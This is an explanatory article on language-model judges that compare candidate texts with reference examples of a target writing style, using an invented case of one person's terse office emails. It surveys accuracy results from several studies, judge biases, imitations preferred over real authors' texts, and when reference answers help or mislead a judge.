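# Language-model judges given reference examples instead of rubrics

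## What does it mean to judge by example?

A language-model judge is a language model used to evaluate text, for instance to score an essay or pick the better of two replies. Most judges are given written criteria or simply asked to choose the better text. A judge can also be given examples of the quality someone wants, such as a few emails by one person, and asked which new text is closer to them. This suits qualities that are easier to show than to describe, but the prompt doesn't specify which features of the examples matter.

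*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of using language models as judges and gave it its first systematic test. The researchers wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended requests, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. These requests have no single right answer for a program to check, and older measures that count words shared with a reference text work poorly on them. Human votes work better but are slow and expensive to collect. The researchers therefore collected human votes on pairs of answers and had several language models vote as well. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. That result is about which answer people prefer in general, so it doesn't show how well a model can judge an answer's resemblance to a sample.

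Developers now use judges to compare finished systems and to check an AI agent's work step by step while it runs (*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, 2026). Judges also supply preferences for training other models (*Fairness or Fluency?*, 2026).

The text being judged is called the candidate. In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single candidate, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it picks one of two candidates, though some prompts also allow a tie.

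### Four emails and two replies

Take an invented case. Ruth writes short, dry emails, and her office wants software that drafts replies in her manner. Here are four that she wrote, on four different matters:

- "Room 4 is full. Room 5 has no chairs. See you in Room 5."
- "Invoice attached. It is March's invoice, now with more history."
- "I can't attend. Please convey my regret in whatever quantity is customary."
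- "The printer is working again. Nobody has claimed responsibility."

A colleague, Sam, now asks when the budget report is due and whether it will be ready. The software drafts two replies. Candidate *a* reads: "Friday. It will be ready, if not loved." Candidate *b* reads: "Hi Sam, thanks so much for checking in! The report is due on Friday, and I'm happy to say it's right on track. Please let me know if you need anything else!"

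The judge reads the four emails, which the prompt presents as the work of one writer, and two drafts labeled A and B. It then chooses the draft that the same writer more probably wrote. The prompt doesn't name any feature of the writing. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used a very similar prompt, with one sample of an author's writing instead of four.

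### Three uses of a reference

The word "reference" covers at least three different things that researchers put in front of a judge.

One kind of reference is an answer key, which gives the correct answer. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), recommends it mainly for factual tasks, where the judge may lack the answer. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores a student's mathematics solution against a key and uses a rubric (a written list of criteria) to decide partial credit. Zheng and colleagues first had the judge solve the problem alone. They then put its solution in the judging prompt as the key, because mistakes in the candidates' working could otherwise mislead it. For Sam's question, the key would be "Friday; yes". Both drafts match it, so it can't be used to rank them.

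Another kind of example is a reference answer, a good response to the same task that the candidates answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried two prompts that use one. RefEval presents the reference as a successful response and has the judge check facts against it and compare how closely each candidate matches it. RefMatch has the judge mainly pick the candidate closer to the reference in meaning and style. In the email case, the reference answer would be the reply Ruth sent to Sam. The judge could then compare the drafts' content as well as their style.

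The last use of a reference is as an exemplar, a sample of the target quality that usually comes from a different task. Exemplars are the main subject from here on. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) showed a judge five texts by one author and two responses to a new prompt, and asked which response the author was more likely to have written. Ruth's emails about a printer and an invoice contain nothing about the budget report, so they can only show the judge how she writes.

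Whether a reference text serves as an exemplar or a reference answer can vary within a single study. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which the judge sees one reference text and two candidates. In one setting, the candidates are human texts, one by the person who wrote the reference and one by somebody else. All three texts differ in content, so the reference is an exemplar. In another setting, a model writes both candidates in response to a request that the researchers reconstructed from the reference. All three texts then share a task, which makes the reference much nearer to a reference answer. The judge and the prompt are the same in both settings.

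Worked verdicts are a different kind of example, because they are examples of judging. Zheng and colleagues tested a "few-shot judge" whose prompt included three finished judgments: one where A won, one where B won and one tie. These show the judge how to reach and report a decision, but they contain no sample of Ruth. In much of the literature, "examples" in a judge's prompt are worked verdicts like these.

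Evidence from answer keys and reference answers applies only partly to exemplars. It can show whether a model uses a comparison text at all, and whether clearer instructions increase that use. It can also reveal habits, such as a preference for the first candidate, that probably persist when the reference is an exemplar instead. It cannot show how accurately a model judges style. Shi and colleagues counted a verdict as correct when the judge chose the output that human annotators had preferred as a response to the instruction. A judge could do well on that measure by checking facts against the reference and ignoring its style. With exemplars, that would be a mistake, because mentioning a printer doesn't make a draft sound more like Ruth.

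*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a judge that was given a reference solution and disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results that students had reached by different reasoning. A judge given examples might likewise mark an answer down for a harmless difference from them. The legal result is a reason to check for this, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

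### The judge as a function

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function of two things: the candidates, and a context that may hold instructions, criteria or examples. One candidate makes the judging pointwise, and two make it pairwise. For a pairwise judge with exemplars, the function is

*J*(*E*, *a*, *b*) → *a* or *b*

where *E* is the set of exemplars, here Ruth's four emails, and *a* and *b* are the candidates. Jangra and colleagues use the same form with a single reference text. They add an assumption: each text has an underlying style, and the reference is close in style to one candidate and not to the other. This gives the question a right answer, which a benchmark needs. Ordinary use offers no such guarantee. If the software had produced two effusive drafts, *J* would still return one of them, and the verdict would only mean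 that this draft was the less unlike Ruth.

A judge with a rubric is *J*(*R*, *a*, *b*), where *R* is the list of criteria. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), people define the standard by writing a rubric and score scale, and the judge applies it. The rubric prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has the judge pass or fail candidate A and then candidate B on each criterion, then record which is better on that criterion. A rubric for Ruth might ask for fewer than fifteen words, no greeting and one understated joke, and anyone can read those criteria and object to them.

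A judge given *E* instead of *R* has to infer what the emails have in common and which of those features matter. Ruth's four emails are short, have no greeting or exclamation marks, and end on a deadpan sentence. They also all concern office business, and none of them answers a question about a deadline. A person would dismiss those last two facts as accidents of the sample, but the prompt contains nothing that rules them out.

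The exemplars also don't show how much weight each feature should get. Suppose one draft were terse but not dry ("Yes, Friday.") and the other dry but not terse ("The report is due on Friday and, by a process I would rather not describe, it will be ready."). Ruth's emails are always both, so they don't show how much of one quality makes up for a lack of the other. A rubric's author could specify this, but only if they had thought of the question.

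The notation also helps define a working judge. If *a* is a genuine email of Ruth's and somebody else wrote *b*, then *b* is a foil, a text known not to belong to the target. A judge that recognizes Ruth's manner should choose *a* over *b*. Replacing *E* with *E′*, four gushing emails by another colleague, is an exemplar swap, and *J*(*E′*, *a*, *b*) should return *b*. If it still returns *a*, the judge was not using the exemplars to decide, even if its first choice looked sensible.

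Prompts used in practice often combine examples and rubrics. Cho and colleagues gave their judge five exemplars and a list of eight features to compare, including length, punctuation and diction, and told it to disregard content. Their judge is closer to *J*(*E*, *R*, *a*, *b*), so its results don't show how well it would have done with the exemplars alone.

### Why show instead of describe?

People often recognise a style of writing they cannot describe. In an email-writing study by Shaikh and colleagues, 16 participants each supplied four sample emails and also wrote and revised a prompt to steer GPT-4. They then compared pairs of outputs on new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4 using the participants' own prompts won 46.9% of its comparisons, and GPT-4 with the sample emails in its prompt won 51.6%. A smaller model that the researchers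 had trained on the same samples won 68.8%.

The two uses of GPT-4 differed by only six wins, with each method taking part in 128 comparisons. The trained model's lead was much larger, which suggests that the samples conveyed something the participants' own prompts did not, although training also differs from prompting in other ways. Many of the participants were doctoral students used to writing prompts, and people with less practice might describe their preferences less well. Because these results concern writing to a standard, they make the case for using examples in judging plausible but do not test it.

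A second reason is that a written rubric replaces the target with the rubric author's summary of it, which can be accurate in some respects and wrong in others. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026), a language model wrote a style profile from some of a person's texts, and the researchers compared it with another text by the same person. For one author of scientific abstracts, the profile predicted sentences of 24 words, and the actual average was 25.5. It also advised against the first person, but the new abstract used "we propose" and "we derive". The samples were partly at fault because they happened to be impersonal, and a judge that read them directly would have started from the same skewed evidence. But the profile had also turned a habit of a few texts into a rule, and a judge given only the rule cannot tell how little evidence supported it.

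Rubrics leave things out even when experts write them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges with human raters and found that they agreed most where a criterion referred to something visible in the text. They agreed less where its meaning seemed to depend on other knowledge the raters had, such as how a learner's essay compares with other learners' essays. The judges may have read the criteria too literally or shared a tendency to avoid top marks, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The wording of a rubric also matters. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a probe given only the rubric, without the response, predicted judges' verdicts better than chance. Part of that could occur without any bias, since most responses will fail a demanding criterion.

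A rubric remains the natural choice when an expert can state the standard. *SoK* describes a test on four American law-school exams in which GPT-5 followed a professor's grades closely when it had the professor's rubric, and less closely when it had only a bare prompt. A rubric for Ruth's emails would be harder to write, because she probably could not say what makes an email hers.

Sometimes no description of a writer's style exists. Steering changes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to alter its output. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) runs a model on a user's own past texts and on style-neutral responses to the same requests, and finds the direction in which the activations differ. It then uses that direction, the steering vector, to push new output towards the user's style. *From Profiles to Steering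 Vectors* (2026) uses a similar method and averages such differences within clusters of examples. A vector built from Ruth's emails would be a long list of numbers with no mention of terseness or jokes, so the obvious standard for judging whether the steered drafts sound like her is more of her emails.

### What can distort the verdict

Several tendencies can pull a verdict away from the exemplars.

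A judge with position bias favours a candidate because of its place in the prompt, so it may pick whichever of *a* and *b* comes first. Length bias favours longer text, or sometimes shorter text, whatever the target. A bias towards longer text would help the effusive draft to Sam even against four emails of under fifteen words. A judge may also mistake shared wording for resemblance, and prefer a draft because it repeats a phrase from the invoice email. Self-preference means favouring text that the judge or a related model wrote, beyond what its quality warrants. An unstated criterion is a standard that affects the verdict but appears in neither the prompt nor the judge's explanation, as when a judge rejects *a* as unprofessional because of its joke, then writes that *b* is closer to Ruth in tone.

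## How well can a judge pick the text that matches the examples?

Accuracy is easiest to measure when the right answer is known. A researcher can pair real texts by the writer of the examples with foils and count how often the judge picks the real one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Cho and colleagues ran this kind of test before using their judge to compare methods of imitating a writer.

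### Telling one person's writing from another's

The judge was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The texts came from two collections, one of students' emails and essays on controversial subjects and one of journalists' news articles.

A judge can pass such a test by matching topic rather than style, for example if all five exemplars are about oil in Chad and only one candidate is. For the students, the researchers therefore used foils that answered the same prompt as the real text. The journalists had no prompts in common, so the foil was another journalist's article whose vocabulary was closest to that of one of the exemplars, as measured by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words. The table shows how often each method chose the real author's text.

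| Method | Exemplars | Student emails and essays | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 1 | 76.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 1 | 78.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 3 | 82.6% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 5 | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, explanation first | 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% |
| Style embeddings | 1 | 71.5% | 61.3% |
| Style embeddings | 3 | 76.8% | 63.0% |
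| Style embeddings | 5 | 78.5% | 63.6% |
| Three untrained people | 5 | 85.4% | not tested |

Adding exemplars helped much more than asking for an explanation. Going from one exemplar to five added more than eleven points, while asking for an explanation added two, about the size of the standard error. The gain from exemplars showed no sign of levelling off at five, the most tested. This makes sense if the judge has to separate a writer's habits from accidents. Five short emails from Ruth are better evidence that she usually writes short emails than a single one, which she might have written in a hurry.

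Shaikh and colleagues used a set-up close to the first row's to evaluate DITTO, their method of training on a writer's samples, but their judge ran on an older model. If that judge was about as accurate as the one in the first row, roughly one in four of its verdicts was wrong.

Cho and colleagues also credit part of their judge's accuracy to the eight style features listed in its prompt, but they published no test without the list. A version that rated each text from 1 to 5 did far worse, mainly because it gave most texts the same score.

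GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, scored 21 points lower than GPT-4o on the student texts with the same five exemplars. This gap suggests that the much stronger models that have since replaced GPT-4o would do better on the same test.

The human result is a useful but rough baseline. Three people without special training judged 100 comparisons, all from the student collection because the news articles were too long for them. They scored four points below GPT-4o, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Even attentive readers failed about one time in seven, which shows that the task is hard. Someone who had worked with the author for years might do much better, but nobody like that took part.

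### A comparison without a judge

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a small language model computes from a text and that places texts by the same author close together. As Abbas explains in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the developers of this embedding trained it on sets of three Reddit comments. The first two were by one author in different conversations, and the third was by someone else in the same conversation as the first. Training moved the first two closer together and pushed the third away, so the model could not succeed by matching topics.

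To choose between candidates *a* and *b*, a program compares their embeddings with that of the exemplars, *e*, and picks *a* if

cos(*e*, *a*) > cos(*e*, *b*)

and *b* otherwise. The cosine measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The result doesn't depend on which candidate comes first, and there is no prompt to word badly.

In the test by Cho and colleagues, embeddings beat GPT-4o mini on the student texts but lost to GPT-4o on both collections. Exemplars beyond the third improved the embeddings' results little. On news, embeddings were 17 points behind GPT-4o, perhaps because journalists write more alike than students do.

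### Where the 97% comes from

Cho and colleagues emphasise an accuracy of about 97% for both collections, but this covers only the ten authors in each collection whom the judge had recognised most reliably. These 20 authors supplied the texts for the rest of the study.

Accuracy varied widely between authors, from 64% to 100% for the students and from 58% to 100% for the journalists, with nine of the 40 journalists below 70%. The researchers suspected that the harder authors wrote less consistently, which would make verdicts about imitations of them unreliable. That is a fair reason to leave them out when comparing writing methods, but it also makes the 97% a poor guide for a new author like Ruth, who could be one of the hard ones. The 97% is probably too high even for the chosen 20, because the same comparisons were used to select the authors and to score the judge, and some authors will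 have made the top ten partly by luck. For a new author, 89.5% and 80.4% are better guides.

In the news test, the judge identified 20 journalists with 90.1% accuracy when the researchers had not matched the foils for topic, but averaged 79% for the same 20 when they had. About eleven points of the higher score therefore seem to have depended on content, even though the judge was instructed to ignore it.

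### When the foil is an imitation

Software that drafts Ruth's emails is meant to sound like her, so its drafts should be harder to tell from her own emails than foils by other people, who write in their own style. Cho and colleagues had their judge compare such imitations with what the author had written for the same prompt. They report win rates, the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the imitation. The judge had to pick one text, so its accuracy is 100% minus the win rate.

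GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, wrote the imitations. Some prompts contained only the task, and some also included samples of the author's writing. Others used the researchers' own method, TICL, which adds the model's earlier failed attempts to the prompt and explains what was wrong with them.

| Imitation by | Judge chose the real student | Judge chose the real journalist |
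|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, task only | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o, with samples | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o, with TICL | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, task only | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, with samples | 56.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, with TICL | 45.5% | 43.0% |

The judge had distinguished these same 20 authors from other people about 97% of the time, but it was wrong more often than right when comparing them with the best imitations. It chose text by Claude with TICL over the real students' writing in 54.5% of comparisons and over the real journalists' writing in 57%.

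A 50% win rate for the imitation would mean that the judge could not tell it from the author's own text. A higher rate cannot mean that the imitation is more authentic, because the author's text is authentic by definition, so it is unclear what the judge was choosing.

Part of the excess over 50% may be noise. Each percentage is based on 300 verdicts, but these come from 150 pairs shown in both orders, and from only ten authors. The results for individual students ranged from 15% to 85%, so an overall rate near 50% can hide strong preferences in both directions. These individual results average 60%, but the paper reports an overall figure of 54.5%, so one of its numbers must be wrong.

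The imitation may also have been closer to the author's usual style than the real text was. Suppose Ruth's real answer to Sam had been "Friday, I think. Priya has the numbers for the second half." That reply has no joke and could have come from anyone. The imitation, "Friday. It will be ready, if not loved", has more in common with her four sample emails. A judge that picks it has correctly identified the reply that better matches the samples, but not the one Ruth wrote. The prompt combined these two questions by asking which option the author more likely wrote "based on style similarity" to the samples.

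TICL also had some advantage with the judge because of how it was developed. Its writing prompt names the same eight features as the judging prompt, and the researchers used a language-model judge to choose the best version of each writing prompt. This process can fit a method to a judge's preferences as well as to a person's writing style.

Or the judge may have responded to something other than the author's style. Its instructions told it to penalise odd or incoherent text that did not appear in the exemplars, which could include a student's slips. A simple preference for its own writing doesn't explain the result, since GPT-4o's imitations beat the students only 31% of the time. On the news articles, Claude did so well without any samples that the researchers suspected the articles had been in its training data.

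The win rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which limits the judge's usefulness. While imitations are poor, a rising win rate against the author is decent evidence that they are improving. Once the win rate nears 50%, a further rise could come from closer imitation, from caricature, or from some quality that the judge favors in any text. Models have become better at both imitating and judging since this test, and its results don't show which has improved more.

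### Accuracy depends on the kind of text

Abbas also tested a judge on model-written foils, using 100 passages from each of six kinds of writing. GPT-4o read the first 500 words of a human text and chose between the real continuation and one written by GPT-4o or Llama-70B-Instruct, an open model by Meta. The table gives the share of correct choices for the judge and for the style embeddings.

| Kind of text | Judge, GPT-4o foil | Embeddings, GPT-4o foil | Judge, Llama foil | Embeddings, Llama foil |
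|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 96% | 70% | 100% | 67% |
| Academic | 73% | 55% | 87% | 55% |
| Blogs | 69% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| News | 67% | 84% | 85% | 88% |
| TV and film scripts | 68% | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| Podcast transcripts | 33% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| All | 68% | 82% | 85% | 81% |

This is only partly a test of style matching. The prompt told the judge that an AI had written one of the continuations, so it could look for signs of AI writing and pay little attention to the opening passage. It could also pick the continuation that followed better from what came before. The fiction came from out-of-copyright books, some of which were probably in GPT-4o's training data.

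On podcast transcripts, the judge scored 33% against GPT-4o's continuations, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually took the model's text for the human one. In one of Abbas's examples, the real speaker rambles a little, as people do when talking, while GPT-4o's version is polished and rhetorical. The embeddings made no mistakes on the same transcripts but did badly on academic prose, where the judge was fairly good.

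A judge that works well on essays may fail on transcripts, even with the same model and prompt. Judges and embeddings also fail in different places, so comparing embeddings is a way to check the judge with little extra compute. Where the two disagree, it is worth having a person read the texts.

### Judging the output of a steered model

In many uses, software generates both candidates, so neither is a real text by the author, and the judge has to say which is nearer to the target. In September 2026, Tran, Bao and Carpuat used a judge this way in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*

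Their method steers a model to rewrite one person's text in another person's style, using a separate direction for each aspect of style. To find the direction for tone, for example, they contrasted a sample of the target author's work with a version that a model rewrote in the opposite tone. They then combined the directions for tone, perspective, structure and figurative language into one steering vector. They compared this method with TinyStyler, a small model that other researchers had trained specifically to transfer style.

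The judge was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The prompt told it to act as a linguist and gave it a reference text by the target author and the two rewrites. It had to write a brief justification and then decide, based on style rather than topic, which rewrite was significantly more likely to be by the same author. It could also answer that either text was plausible. The prompt mentioned sentence structure, tone and a few other broad features, but did not describe the target author.

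Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the steered text in 71.2% of comparisons on Reddit posts, 80.8% on tweets and 93.9% on longer pieces. The researchers also showed people 70 of the Reddit items, with three judgments on each. People preferred the steered text too, but less often, at 61.6%. The judge saw all 3,600 Reddit items, while people saw a selection of the shortest. Both Reddit results favor the steered text, but they don't establish how much better it is. An imperfect judge's win rate needs correcting before it can be used to measure the size of an improvement.

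Three style embeddings gave more mixed results. On Reddit, two of them scored TinyStyler's output as closer to the target author, one by a wide margin (0.788 against 0.678, where 1 is a perfect match), and the third favoured the steered text. Only one favoured TinyStyler on tweets, and none did on the longer pieces. In a simpler task that only involved changing between formal and informal English, all three embeddings favoured TinyStyler, while the judge's choices were almost evenly split.

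Tran and colleagues give two reasons to discount the Reddit embeddings. TinyStyler's developers used one of these embeddings to build it, so that measure may favour it. TinyStyler's outputs were also more than four times as long as the source texts, which gives an embedding more style to detect. Both reasons are reasonable, and the human preferences support them. But length can also sway a judge, so the judge's choices are not neutral evidence about which measure is right.

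The researchers also did not check the judge, GPT-4.1, on texts by known authors. They did check their steering directions this way, testing whether a target author's text lay further along them than a foil author's text. They could have used the same pairs to test the judge.

One of their sample outputs shows why that would have been worth doing. The target author's posts contain a couple of bursts of capital letters. The steered text, about a footballer's contract, is mostly capitals, with several words misspelt past recognition. It clearly has something of the author's style, but it reads more like a parody than a likeness. A judge asked only which of two texts is closer to the author's posts might still choose it.

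### Agreement with people is a different measure

When there is no known author, researchers often check a judge against human opinion instead. *Writing Like the Best* (Liu and Chang, 2025) did this for factual writing modelled on an exemplar. For example, a system was given an encyclopedia entry on one Russian district and had to write a similar entry on a neighbouring district. One judge rated how well the result imitated the exemplar's structure and choice of points, and another rated how well it adapted them to the new subject.

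The researchers then counted how often the judge and a human preferred the same output in a pair. Excluding ties, the judge and the human agreed 79.0% of the time on imitation and 82.9% on adaptation. Two humans agreed with each other about as often, 79.2% of the time on imitation and 80.8% on adaptation.

The 79% agreement between judge and human is encouraging for structure, which the prompt described in words and a reader can check point by point. It is weaker evidence that a judge can match a person's manner of writing. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, because the judge and the human can make the same mistake. The judge gave full marks for imitation to a copy of the exemplar with only the topic's name changed.

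### Would counterexamples help?

A judge given only examples of the target has to infer what doesn't belong. An obvious remedy is to add counterexamples, such as a colleague's emails marked "not Ruth". The evidence on whether this helps is indirect, but some of it is useful.

*Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) studies how models learn from examples to spot advertisements for illegal goods and services. In one experiment, Mistral 7B, a small open model, received 32 example texts that were not labelled as illicit or harmless, and it did worse than with no examples. It wrongly flagged 42% of harmless texts, compared with 8% when the examples were labelled. The unlabelled examples did not convey the rule, and the model defaulted to labelling most texts illicit.

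A judge with exemplars has more to go on than that, because "these are all by one author" is itself a label. The result is still a reason not to expect a judge to infer the purpose of a set of texts from the texts alone. A model can learn a good deal from labels, though. With 32 or more labelled examples, Mistral did about as well when Wu and colleagues swapped the words "illicit" and "benign" or replaced them with 0 and 1, so it must have worked out the rule from how the labels were paired with the texts. With fewer than 16, arbitrary labels worked poorly. Few people who want a judge of their own style will have 32 samples and as many counterexamples.

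TICL provides evidence about writing rather than judging. On the student texts, GPT-4o with samples alone beat the real author 21% of the time. Adding its own failed attempts, marked as failures, raised this to 23.5%, and adding explanations of the failures raised it to 31%. With the same additions, Claude's win rate rose from 43.5% to 46% and then to 54.5%. For both models, the failed attempts alone added 2.5 points and the explanations added at least three times as much. These win rates come from the judge that came to prefer imitations to real authors' texts, so they may partly measure how well the outputs matched that judge's preferences.

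Cho and colleagues also found that counterexamples can backfire in two ways. Smaller models kept writing in the style of the texts marked as bad. When GPT-4o received the prompts developed for Claude, which included Claude's failures, its win rate fell to 18.3%, lower than with samples alone.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), people edited GPT-4o's summaries to suit either children or busy managers. In one condition, the model was given up to five of the person's earlier edits, each shown as a counterexample (the text before the edit) and its correction (the text after). Over ten summaries, its drafts did not come significantly closer to what the 13 people in that condition wanted. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from showing the edits.

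None of these experiments compared a judge given counterexamples with one given only exemplars. If the writing results carry over, the choice of counterexample will matter. A gushing email marked "not Ruth" would teach a judge to reject exclamation marks, which it could probably learn from her own emails. A terse email from another dry colleague would be more informative, because the judge would have to find what sets Ruth apart from other people who write briefly.

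## When does a reference improve the verdict, and when is it ignored or misleading?

A judge can use a comparison text well, read too much into it, or ignore it. Most of the evidence on which of these happens comes from reference answers, because researchers can run the same judge on the same task with and without the reference. They can't do this with Ruth's emails, because without them a judge has no way to tell which draft sounds more like her.

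### What a good reference adds

Shi and colleagues measured the gain with 11 open models as judges. The judges chose between the outputs in 1,385 pairs from five datasets covering general instructions, conversations and summaries. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. The table gives the judges' average accuracy against human choices, with every pair shown in both orders.

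| Prompt | Reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt from earlier work | No | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | No | 73.7% |
| Two earlier prompts that add a reference | Yes | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% |

Simply including a reference accounts for little of the improvement. The two earlier prompts include one with little guidance on how to use it, and they gained only about two points over their counterparts without one. RefEval's prompt includes an explanation of what the reference is for, and it gained 5.4 points over the researchers' own otherwise very similar prompt without a reference.

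RefEval still contains a rubric. Like the reference-free prompt, it has the judge prefer outputs that follow the instruction precisely, get the facts right and avoid needless explanation. The judge must also compare each output with the reference and mark down anything that goes beyond it. In the notation used for Ruth's emails, RefEval is *J*(*R*, *r*, *a*, *b*), where *r* is the reference answer, and its 79.1% was achieved with the rubric and the reference together.

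RefMatch comes closer to asking only about resemblance, but it also has rules. What has to match depends on the instruction, and shared words or formatting don't count if an output fails the instruction. Another variant, with almost no rules, showed the judge three references and asked which output was more similar to them as a set. On four of the datasets it scored 76.2%, between the basic prompt's 72.4% and RefMatch's 77.0%. On one of these, where the worse outputs were designed to be superficially attractive, it scored 67.4% against RefMatch's 74.1%. The two prompts differ in other ways, but the result suggests that asking only about similarity leaves a judge vulnerable to being misled by superficial likeness.

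Weak judges gained the most from RefEval. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% with the reference-free prompt to 69.6% with RefEval, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rose from 85.6% to 85.9%. The mid-sized Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written, it scored 87.6% with RefEval, 86.9% with the basic prompt and 84.6% with RefMatch. A judge that can already assess an answer may lose accuracy when the prompt has it consider only how closely the answer resembles the reference.

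The quality of the reference matters as well. On four of the datasets, references from GPT-4o raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 2.4 points, while references from a 7-billion-parameter model raised it by 0.2. Strong judges can still benefit from better references. After an expert rewrote 23 references in the adversarial dataset without seeing the candidates, GPT-4.1's accuracy there rose from 86.7% to 88.6%. GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, but the researchers had picked those 23 cases because GPT-4o had got them wrong, so its accuracy was unlikely to fall.

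### Removing the reference or the rubric

In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a judging prompt that contained a rubric and a reference, then removed one part at a time. The candidates were model-written essays, stories, speeches and other texts in Chinese and English. The references were mostly professional human writing, and the researchers derived a writing task from each one. The table shows how often the judge's scores ranked two candidates in the same order as scores from people with a background in writing.

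| Prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from a brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference hurt results more than removing the rubric on every task. The four-point difference in the first column could be chance, since each task had only 50 instructions, but the 16-point difference in the last column is less likely to be. The result is also plausible, because a brief of under a hundred words leaves most of a text unspecified, and the reference shows one professional way of filling in the rest.

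The 56% is still suspiciously low. The judge was GPT-5.2, a far stronger model than those in Shi and colleagues' test, yet it did little better than guessing without a reference. These tasks may be harder, but part of the drop could also come from removing a reference that the rest of the prompt relied on. Feng and colleagues did not test the reference alone, so their results show that each part helped when the others were present.

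Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice when they built *L2-Bench*, a benchmark of language-teaching tasks such as planning a lesson for teenagers. Their judge passes or fails a response on one criterion at a time. They tested three models with four kinds of prompt, which either included or omitted an expert reference answer and either asked for a plain verdict or added reasoning and worked examples. They chose the plain prompt with the reference, run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. This judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 92.3% of 326 criteria, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.746. The researchers weighed accuracy, stability and cost together, so their choice supports including a reference but doesn't show how much it improves accuracy.

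In the same study, people who graded the expert reference answers against the rubric passed them on only 80.9% of the criteria. A rubric and a reference will therefore sometimes conflict, so the prompt for a judge given both should specify which has priority.

### One good answer among many

A correct reference can still make the verdict worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, as a judge to find factual errors in summaries of news stories. Human annotators had already labelled each of the 632 sentences, about half of which contained an error. The judge saw the summary by itself, with the original article, with a human-written reference summary, or with both.

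| Shown with the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really contain an error. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The article raised precision by 0.195, and adding the reference removed 0.160 (82%) of that gain.

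With both the article and a reference summary, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences, up from 84% with the article alone, but it also flagged more than twice as many correct ones. Kumar and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the fact that an article can have more than one acceptable summary. For example, an article about a flood might report the deaths, the damage and the mayor's resignation. If the reference covers only the deaths and the damage, and the candidate summary accurately mentions the resignation, a judge that treats the reference as the only good summary finds no support for the resignation and reports an error.

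It is less obvious why the judge did this when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, but they did not test this. The news result also comes from one judge and one dataset, although two repeat runs gave almost the same figures.

A reference helped when a question had only one right answer. On 500 factual questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.645 with neither. Adding the reference to the passage raised accuracy by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage arose because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge only has to match the two. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher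 with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%).

The judge that scored 0.645 had seen the question along with the answer. When the researchers hid the question, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, and the share of correct answers the judge rejected fell from 54% to 20%. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to generate its own answer and grade against it. This is a guess, because the two prompts also differed in wording, but it suggests that a judge without a reference may create one.

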